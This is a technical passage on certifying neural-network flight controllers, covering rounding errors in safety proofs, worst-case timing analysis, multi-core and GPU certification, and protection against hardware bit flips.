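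Jia and Rinard describe a way to make different implementations agree exactly. If every weight and every neuron's output is a multiple of a chosen step, each exact sum is also a multiple of some step. As long as the implementation's error is less than half the sum's step, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum. *Binarised* networks, whose weights and neuron outputs take only two values, are the extreme case, and verifiers for them can be both sound and complete. The logic circuits of Kresse and Lampert have a similar advantage because gates and lookup tables do no rounding.

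Networks with coarser numbers may be less accurate, and they are not necessarily easier to verify. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, note that verifying *quantised* networks, which use low-precision integers, is PSPACE-hard. This means that it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Those problems include the NP-complete ones, such as verifying real-valued ReLU networks, and most computer scientists believe that they also include harder ones. A proof about the original network is not enough to verify the quantised one, because quantising changes the function the network computes.

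### Control proofs that allow for rounding

Teuber and colleagues split the problem into two easier parts. They prove that the control loop stays safe even if every command is wrong by up to some amount δ, then generate fixed-point code whose total rounding error is at most δ. Ordinary verifiers for real-valued networks can do most of the first part, and the second part needs only an error analysis of the code.

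The method extends VerSAILLE, which proves that a network stays within a control envelope already proved safe in differential dynamic logic. The extension treats rounding as a game between two players, Demon and Angel. Demon picks a command that the envelope permits, and Angel changes it by up to δ and controls the environment. The envelope is *robust* if Demon can always keep the system safe.

Some safety envelopes proved in real arithmetic are unsafe in finite precision. Suppose a robot at distance p from a wall can only stop or move forwards, and can change its speed v every T seconds. The rule p − Tv ≥ 0 is safe in real arithmetic, but once the robot reaches the wall, the only permitted speed is exactly 0, and any positive error causes a collision. Braking earlier doesn't help, because small errors can keep moving the robot forwards. The robot needs to be able to reverse, with the stricter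 rule p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0, where δ bounds the error in speed.

For the tilting machine x(next) = 1.2x + u, a barrier at a tilt of 5, the point of no return, is valid in real arithmetic because 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5. This holds only if the command is exactly −1. If rounding changes the command to −0.99, the next tilt is 5.01, which is past the barrier. A barrier at 4.5 tolerates a command error of 0.1, because 1.2 × 4.5 − 0.9 = 4.5.

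For the robot, Teuber and colleagues proved that one controller was safe with errors of up to 0.25 in both the measured distance and the speed. A plain 32-bit version had a rounding error of about 0.000005, far smaller than the proof required. Their tools found a version with at most 17 bits per number that still stayed within the limit and took 30 clock cycles instead of 68.

They then applied the method to neural networks from cars and aircraft:

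| Network | Proof in real arithmetic | Proof with errors allowed | Time to generate the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, continuous acceleration | 2 min | 9 min | 1.5 h |
| Cruise control, three possible actions | 59 s | 1 min | 2.0 h |
| Collision avoidance, "do not climb" | 19 min | 27 min | 1.7 h |
| Collision avoidance, "do not descend" | 16 min | 19 min | 1.8 h |

The earlier work on VerSAILLE already included a proof for the first cruise-control network. However, the network's envelope was not robust because it relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate, and extra precision would not have fixed this. Teuber and colleagues had to revise the envelope and prove it again before they could verify the network.

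The last two rows cover the two collision-avoidance networks already proved safe in real arithmetic, which are now also proved safe in fixed-point code. The code needs numbers of up to 42 bits, so such a proof may require more precision than engineers would otherwise choose. The guarantee still depends on the original model's assumptions, including that the other aircraft flies level, and on the tools that calculate the error and turn the code into hardware. The method also needs an envelope to start from, which limits it to systems with physics that engineers can describe.

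### What would close the gap

This dispute weakens proofs about the network and the control loop the most, because their main advantage is covering every input, and rounding invalidates that claim. DO-333 requires developers to justify a proof's assumptions, and no computer satisfies the assumption of exact arithmetic.

Compiled networks are nearly as vulnerable to rounding errors. The limiter that fails in 16-bit arithmetic is a compiled network, and its full traceability does not prevent the failure. But developers of compiled networks can fix such problems more easily. A compiler could attach a rounding bound to each translation rule, or it could build the limiter from minimum and maximum operations, which keep the command in range.

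Finite precision weakens the evidence from learning assurance less, because learning assurance already requires tests on the target computer, and any test above 2,047 would expose the limiter's fault. Those tests still show the effects of rounding only for the inputs that the team tried. If a readable program replaces the network, avionics developers can bound its rounding errors with the tools they already have for ordinary code. Finite precision weakens the evidence for conventional safety monitors least. A limiter made of comparisons has nothing to round, and a monitor that predicts the next tilt needs only a slightly wider margin.

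For a proof about a neural controller to count as evidence about the aircraft, the developer would need to supply:

- a model description that fixes the number formats, the order of operations, the rounding and the treatment of numbers out of range;
- a proof of the safety property that leaves a margin for errors in the command;
- a proof, over the whole operational design domain, that the rounding error is smaller than the margin;
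- tests showing that the compiler and the processor follow the description.

The tilting machine shows that this can be easy. If the controller works in 16-bit floating point and the tilt stays within 4.5, the rounding errors in the command add up to less than 0.01, a tenth of the error the barrier allows. The same controller given raw sensor readings up to 4,095 would fail at the third item.

The final item could use the detector sums of Szász and colleagues. If the description specifies 32-bit arithmetic from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ must evaluate to 0 on the target. If the result is 1, the compiler has reordered the sum or the processor is holding extra precision, and the developer can find this out before either affects a command.

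## Whether timing and hardware faults can be bounded

A correct command can still cause an accident if it arrives late. Suppose the tilting machine, x(next) = 1.2x + u, has a tilt of 4.5, which is within its barrier. If the controller sends no command for one step, the tilt grows to 5.4, and the controller can no longer recover. Proofs about the control loop assume that every command arrives on time, and the developer needs separate evidence for that assumption.

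Researchers who turn networks into plain C code expect this evidence to be easy to get, because a feedforward network performs the same operations in the same order for every input. Engineers who have tried to certify the hardware are less optimistic, because a large network runs fast enough only on chips that do thousands of operations at once, and manufacturers seldom publish how the chips schedule the work.

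### How to calculate a worst-case time

The *worst-case execution time* (WCET) of a piece of code is an upper bound on how long it can take on given hardware. Running the code many times and recording the longest run doesn't establish this bound, because the slowest case may never have come up. A static analysis tool calculates the bound from the executable instead:

1. It maps every path that the program can take through its instructions.
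2. It finds the largest number of times that each loop can repeat.
3. It uses a model of the processor to work out the longest time for each block of instructions. The model has to include the pipeline, which works on several instructions at once, and the caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data.
4. It finds the path with the greatest total time.

In a feedforward network, the number of times a loop repeats depends only on the fixed layer sizes, whereas in ordinary programs it may depend on the data. The network's only branch is the one inside ReLU.

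Suppose a processor takes 4 cycles to multiply a number by a weight and add the result to a sum. A ReLU takes 3 cycles if its input is positive and 2 if it is not. The example controller has four weights and two ReLUs, so a run takes at most 4 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 22 cycles. It takes all 22 whenever z is above 1, and its fastest run takes 20.

An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, six layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, so each run needs 5 × 50 + 5 × (50 × 50) + 50 × 5 = 13,000 multiplications. With its 300 ReLUs included, a run takes at least 52,600 cycles and at most 52,900, or about half a millisecond at 100 million cycles per second. Christensen and colleagues note that collision-avoidance systems of this family update their advice about once a second, so even a slow processor has plenty of time.

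According to *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020), the source code of common frameworks is often unsuitable for static timing analysis. Developers who run a network in the framework that trained it therefore often rely on measurements, which give weak guarantees. The paper proposes compiling the trained network to C code that contains only simple constructs, which existing timing tools can analyze.

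The difficulty grows with the size of the network. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the second joint report by EASA and Daedalean, estimates that a network that finds objects in 12-megapixel images needs about 10 trillion operations per second to process six images per second. If a multiplication and its addition count as two operations, this is about 830 billion multiplications per image. The report also lists a small network for reading handwritten digits, which is useful for comparison.

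| Network | Multiplications per run | Time at 4 cycles each and 1 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| Example controller | 4 | 16 nanoseconds |
| ACAS Xu network | 13,000 | 52 microseconds |
| Digit reader, 32 × 32 pixels | 275,000 | 1.1 milliseconds |
| Object detector, 12 megapixels | 830 billion | 56 minutes |

A processor that is easy to analyse is fast enough for most controllers that read a few sensors, but far too slow for one that uses a high-resolution camera.

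### Generating analysable C with ACETONE

The most developed tool for producing such code in aviation is ACETONE. De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (2022), in *ACETONE*, presented it as a way to meet avionics requirements for tracing and timing. The researchers come from Airbus, the University of Toulouse and ONERA, the French aerospace research centre. The tool reads a description of a trained feedforward network, orders the layers and generates C code for each from a template. The generated code stores each layer's output in an array whose size and location are fixed before the program runs.

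The C code generated for the example controller would have one section for the two neurons and another for the output. A reviewer can trace each section to a layer in the ML Model Description, but for a trained network, a reviewer can't trace the code any further than that.

OTAWA, a static timing tool, then calculates an upper bound on the compiled code's execution time. The team used a set of realistic networks to compare ACETONE with Keras2c, which also converts networks to C, and microTVM, the version of the TVM compiler for very small computers. A public package lets other researchers generate code with Keras2c and ACETONE and check that it gives the same answers as the original network. ONERA's *ACETONE*, the tool's code repository, includes a similar check on 1,000 inputs each for a collision-avoidance network and a digit-recognition network. These checks cover only sample inputs,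 so a developer who relies on ACETONE without reviewing its output would still have to qualify the tool.

Image networks spend most of their time on convolutions, which slide a small set of weights across the image. Programmers usually rewrite a convolution as a matrix multiplication and compute it with a fast library. De Albuquerque Silva's thesis, summarised in ISAE-SUPAERO's *Soutenance de thèse* (2024), found that the available libraries are incompatible with avionics requirements. She wrote a replacement that multiplies the matrices block by block, and rules for predicting how many times the processor will access memory and how often the data will be missing from the cache. Bounding the execution time requires these numbers because fetching data from main memory can take many times as long as fetching it from the cache.

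### Four cores instead of one

Aircraft makers are moving from single-core to multi-core processors. In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) use the additional cores to shorten the running time of the code ACETONE generates. They treat each layer as a task with a known worst-case time and each connection between layers as a possible transfer delay. A scheduler decides before flight which core runs each layer and when, and the schedule never changes.

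Finding the shortest schedule is NP-complete. For random graphs of 50 tasks, an exact solver took nearly an hour on average or ran out of time, while a simpler method took less than two minutes and came close to the best answer. The simpler method sometimes schedules the same layer on several cores, because repeating the computation can be quicker than sending the result from one core to another.

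The cores exchange data through shared memory. Each ordered pair of cores has an array for the data and a flag that signals to the sender when the array is free and to the receiver when the data are ready. Four cores need 24 arrays and flags in total, and 20 cores would need 760, but safety-critical systems rarely use more than four cores because of certification costs.

The team tried this on a network modelled on GoogLeNet, an image classifier in which some layers form parallel branches:

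| | One core | Four cores | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated bound, whole network | 29.0 billion cycles | 26.8 billion cycles | 8% |
| Calculated bound, parallel part | 4.81 billion | 2.60 billion | 46% |
| Measured time, whole network | 2.42 billion | 2.22 billion | 8% |
| Measured time, parallel part | 0.272 billion | 0.186 billion | 31% |

Two convolutions near the start account for 83 percent of the bound, and each has to finish before the next layer can begin. Even if the parallel part took no time, the bound would fall by only 17 percent. Splitting the convolutions would help more, but it would make the scheduling problem larger.

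The calculated and measured rows are not comparable because they are for different processors. The team tested a Texas Instruments chip with four ARM cores, but OTAWA has no model of it, so they calculated the bounds for another ARM processor, the lpc2138. The agreement on 8 percent is also less reassuring than it looks, because the parallel part accounts for only 86 million of the 200 million cycles by which the measured total falls, and the two large convolutions ran at nearly the same speed as before.

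More seriously, the bound leaves out the delays that cores cause one another. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues put these delays outside the scope of their study and add a margin to every task to represent them. This margin needs its own justification, because copying the input took 3.4 times as long in the measurements when all four cores did it at the same time as it did on one core.

### Interference between cores

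Suppose one read from shared memory takes 10 cycles and four cores take turns. A core may have to wait for the other three, so its read can take 40 cycles. If an ACAS Xu network fetches each of its 13,000 weights this way, the reads alone could take 520,000 cycles instead of 130,000. The calculation takes about a tenth of that. The weights take up only 53 kilobytes, so the developer can avoid the problem by copying them once into memory that only one core uses. On most processors, the weights of a 100-million-weight network would not fit in such memory.

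EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) sets out what an applicant has to show. It applies when a processor has at least two active cores and any of its software, or the hardware item containing it, is at Level A, B or C. The FAA published a counterpart, *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024). The applicant must:

- record the settings that affect timing, such as which cores are active and at what speed they run;
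- identify every *interference channel*, meaning any feature of the processor through which one program can disturb another, and verify the protection against it;
- show that all the programs together never demand more memory access or other resources than the processor can supply, even in the worst case.

One way to meet these objectives is *robust partitioning*, which guarantees each program its own share of time and memory whatever the others do.

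An applicant may skip the interference analysis if nothing on the processor is above Level C and the safety analysis doesn't call for robust partitioning, although this limits how the team can verify the software. Since the draft standard for trained networks only goes up to Level C, many of the first applicants could skip the analysis. They would have to do it if they put the network on the same processor as a Level A safety monitor.

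EASA also exempts some arrangements, including cores that act only as graphics processors or other co-processors under the control of another core. The exemption requires that only conventional data buses connect the cores, with no shared memory, cache or internal interconnect. Most small computers with a built-in graphics processor would fail this condition. *Towards the Certification of Hybrid Architectures* (2024), from a project supported by the French civil aviation authority, focuses on interference on hardware accelerators.

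### What a graphics processor would have to show

DO-254 is the hardware counterpart of DO-178C, and EASA's AMC 20-152A explains how to apply it, including to parts bought ready-made. In 2024, Cima and colleagues added an appendix that goes through these objectives for graphics processors (GPUs) and explains why Daedalean prefers other chips.

| What the applicant needs | Difficulty with a high-end GPU |
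|---|---|
| Data sheets, manuals and lists of known faults | Manufacturers treat much of this as a trade secret and may fix faults without announcing them |
| A mature design | Manufacturers replace designs after a few years, while aircraft stay in service much longer |
| Assurance for microcode, the built-in programs that run the chip | One AMD chip comes with about 650 kilobytes of it, in binary form only |
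| Evidence of reliability outside the maker's stated operating limits | The chip changes its own speed with temperature and voltage, by rules that buyers may not know |
| At Levels A and B, evidence that unused functions cannot disturb the used ones | Buyers have no full description of the functions |

Two chips sold as the same product may have different timing, because manufacturers disable faulty regions of a chip after production and data then take different routes around them.

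Daedalean has some interest in this conclusion because it builds its products on other hardware, but it also tried to use GPUs. The company reverse-engineered an open-source GPU driver and signed the legal agreements manufacturers asked for, but still could not get enough information to finish the work.

Closed GPU libraries often contain many versions of the same calculation and try them while the program runs to find the fastest, a practice known as *kernel tuning*. The choice can change the order of additions and therefore the rounding. A developer can fix the choice in advance for a particular chip, but Cima and colleagues doubt that a person could review the resulting code.

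They conclude that meeting AMC 20-193 on a GPU is hard but not infeasible. A network uses only a few small programs, and groups of GPU cores run the same program almost in step on different data. This regularity should make timing analysis easier, and a team could build a good timing model of each program by measuring it systematically. The obstacle is mostly commercial, because aviation buys too few chips to persuade manufacturers to disclose more.

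Other industries use GPUs more readily and have started to study how to isolate the programs running on them. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) points out that ISO/IEC TR 5469 proposes running several different networks and voting on their outputs, and that each network must also finish on time. Running them all on one GPU creates the contention that the timing argument has to exclude. For medical devices, *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) treats stable outputs and reliable timing as separate properties and proposes that manufacturers measure both before sale, while other programs compete for the same chip. This is a sensible acceptance test, but measurement cannot establish the timing bound that aviation expects.

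### Accelerators built for analysis

The alternative is to build the accelerator from parts that the developer can inspect. A *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA) is a chip whose logic circuits the buyer configures. It lets the developer control the memory and the order of operations, but the developer then has to verify a processor design as well as a network. Cima and colleagues expect most such designs to have their own small instruction set, because building one fixed network into the circuit is practical only for trivial cases. The compiler for those instructions also needs assurance.

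*Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), by Faure-Gignoux and co-authors at Airbus and ONERA, presents a new compiler for the VTA, an existing open design that multiplies 8-bit integers in blocks of 16 by 16. A Daedalean accelerator uses a similar design. The VTA originally depended on the TVM compiler, whose many transformations make it hard to trace a result back to the network. The new compiler pads the matrices with zeros, splits them into blocks, generates instructions from a template and encodes everything in binary. Each step produces a file that a reviewer can check.

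Padding would widen the 50-neuron layers of an ACAS Xu network to 64 neurons. The whole network would fill 88 of the 1,024 blocks in the chip's weight memory, so all the weights would fit at once. Padding would also raise the number of multiplications from 13,000 to about 22,500, which hardly matters if the timing becomes predictable. So far the researchers have run only a small network that reads digits, and only in simulators.

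A different hardware design makes timing easy to bound. *MultiVic* (Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues, 2025) gives each core a private memory, and a separate management core moves data in and out on a schedule fixed in advance. Only the external main memory varies in timing, so a bound requires little more than a worst-case model of that memory. The method requires the same data flow for every input. A network that skipped multiplications by zero to save time would break this rule unless the schedule allowed for the worst case.

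Kirschner and colleagues ran a matrix multiplication 100 times on an FPGA and found that its execution time varied very little. But their best version took about 729 million cycles, or 7 seconds, for roughly a billion multiplications. At that rate, the object detector in the earlier table would need more than an hour and a half per image. The test was a hand-written benchmark on a prototype, and the team has not yet built the compiler needed to run whole networks.

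Many published timing figures for FPGAs are less strict than they sound. *Deep Learning-Based Detection of Electrical Faults and Power Quality Disturbances* (2026) reports an average of 6.90 milliseconds per sample for a network that monitors aerospace power systems, and a "worst-case" of 14.40 milliseconds, more than twice the average. Both figures are measurements, and the method does not rule out a longer time for another sample.

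### When a bit flips

Timing analysis assumes that the hardware works. Cosmic rays and particles from the chip's packaging occasionally flip a stored bit without damaging the chip. Engineers call this a *soft error*. *V-ABFT* (2026) notes that newer chips are more vulnerable because their smaller transistors need less charge to flip.

The effect depends on which bit flips. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. In the example controller, the first output weight is 1, which the computer stores with an exponent of 127, or 01111111 in binary. If the last of those bits flips, the exponent becomes 126 and the weight becomes 0.5. At z = 3 the command is then

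u = 0.5 × 4 − 2 − 1 = −1

instead of +1. Other bits of the same weight have other effects:

| Bit that flips | New weight | Command at z = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −1 | −7 |
| First exponent bit | Infinity | Infinity |
| Second exponent bit | About 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | −3 |
| Last exponent bit | 0.5 | −1 |
| First fraction bit | 1.5 | 3 |
| Last fraction bit | 1.0000001 | 1.0000005 |

How long the error lasts matters as much as its size. If the wrong weight affects only one command to an upright tilting machine, the machine tilts to −0.5 and recovers. If the weight stays wrong in memory, the tilt grows to 3.9 after seven steps and 6.1 after eight, and the machine falls over. A proof about the original weights does not cover behavior after the flip, because the computer is then running a different network.

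Researchers study these faults by flipping bits deliberately, a method called *fault injection*. *Unicorn-CIM* (2025) finds that errors in the exponent damage a network's accuracy most, errors in the sign less, and errors in the fraction hardly at all. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) explains the exponent result mathematically. Flipping exponent bit j, counting from 0 at the right, multiplies or divides a weight by 2 to the power 2ʲ, while a change in the fraction stays bounded.

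The finding about fractions is reassuring for classifiers, but it doesn't carry over to controllers. A classifier gives the same answer as long as the highest score stays highest, whereas in the example controller, a flip in the first fraction bit triples the command. A safety case also has to consider the worst single flip rather than average accuracy. For a network the size of ACAS Xu, whose 13,305 weights and biases contain 425,760 bits, a developer could inject every possible single-bit flip.

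Number formats without exponents limit the damage a hardware fault can do. In the readable circuit that approximates the limiter by counting thresholds, each threshold adds at most 0.1 to the command, so one corrupted threshold changes the command by at most 0.1.

### What protection costs

Error-correcting memory is the standard defence. *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) describes the usual code, which corrects any single flipped bit in a word and detects any two. It needs 7 extra bits for a 32-bit word, so an ACAS Xu network would grow from about 53 to 65 kilobytes, a small increase for a controller. For networks with many millions of weights, *UniCASE* (2026) reduces the overhead by using fault injection to find the bits that affect accuracy most and protecting those most strongly. An authority would have to ask whether accuracy is the right way to choose which bits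 to protect.

| Protection | What it misses | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Faults in the calculation | 22% more memory for 32-bit words, plus logic |
| Periodic checksum of the weights | Faults between checks, and faults in the calculation | A pass through the weights each time |
| Checked matrix multiplication | Errors too small to distinguish from rounding | About 2% more multiplications for a layer of 50 neurons |
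| Range limit on the command | Wrong commands within the range | Two or three comparisons |
| Two cores in lockstep | Faults in weights that both cores read | Twice the processing |
| Three separate copies and a vote | Faults that affect two copies in the same way | Three times the hardware, plus the voter |

A periodic checksum must run often enough for the computer to find and reload a damaged weight before the physical system is beyond recovery. For the tilting machine, the limit is seven steps, since it cannot recover after eight.

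Checked matrix multiplication, the method that *V-ABFT* refines, also catches errors in the arithmetic. In the example controller, the two neurons receive z + 1 and z − 1, which should add up to 2z, or 6 when z = 3. If the first input weight has changed to 0.5, the neurons receive 2.5 and 2, and the total of 4.5 reveals the fault. The totals seldom match exactly because of rounding, so the developer has to choose how large a difference counts as a fault. *V-ABFT* sets this threshold from the variance of the numbers, to catch exponent errors without raising false alarms.

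Range limits take little computation but catch only some faults. A limiter after the network would stop the command of 3 but not the command of −1, which is entirely wrong but within range. It may also pass NaN, the special value for "not a number". If the first output weight becomes infinite while its neuron is off, the computer multiplies infinity by zero and gets NaN. Every less-than or greater-than comparison with NaN is false, so the limiter would reach its last branch, which returns the input unchanged, and pass NaN to the actuator. The programmer therefore has to test for NaN separately.

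Conventional flight computers face the same particles and already use most of these defences, so random faults are not an objection specific to neural networks. Large networks mainly increase the exposure. A network with 100 million weights has about 7,500 times as many bits that a particle could flip as an ACAS Xu network with the same number of bits per weight.

### What each position can claim on each kind of hardware

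| Evidence | One core running plain C | Several cores, or an accelerator open to inspection | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning assurance | Test results and a calculated time bound | The same, if the developer also bounds interference | Test results and measured times |
| Proofs about the network or the loop | The proof, with its timing assumption justified | The same, if the schedule and the order of operations are fixed | A proof about the model, with timing and order of operations unproved |
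| Compiled network | Tracing from the program to the machine code | Tracing, if each compiler step is open to review | Tracing as far as the closed libraries |
| Readable program in place of the network | The evidence for ordinary software | The same; logic circuits can run directly on an FPGA | Little reason to use one |
| Safety monitor | A bounded monitor, if partitioning protects it from the network | The same, with separate cores or chips | Full evidence for the monitor, on a separate processor |

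Unfamiliar hardware weakens learning assurance least, because its evidence already consists of measurements. At Level C, an authority might accept measured times with a generous margin for a system that only advises a pilot. Unfamiliar hardware weakens proofs more. For example, VerSAILLE's guarantee requires the controller to run at least once every T seconds, so it no longer holds if a single run is late.

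Monitoring is the only approach that can support a strong claim about timing and hardware faults while the network runs on a GPU. If no command arrives by a fixed deadline, the monitor's own processor must hand control to the backup, just as it would after a dangerous command. The monitor's running time must also be bounded. The bound is easy to calculate for a monitor that only compares two numbers, but much harder for one that predicts many possible states at each step.
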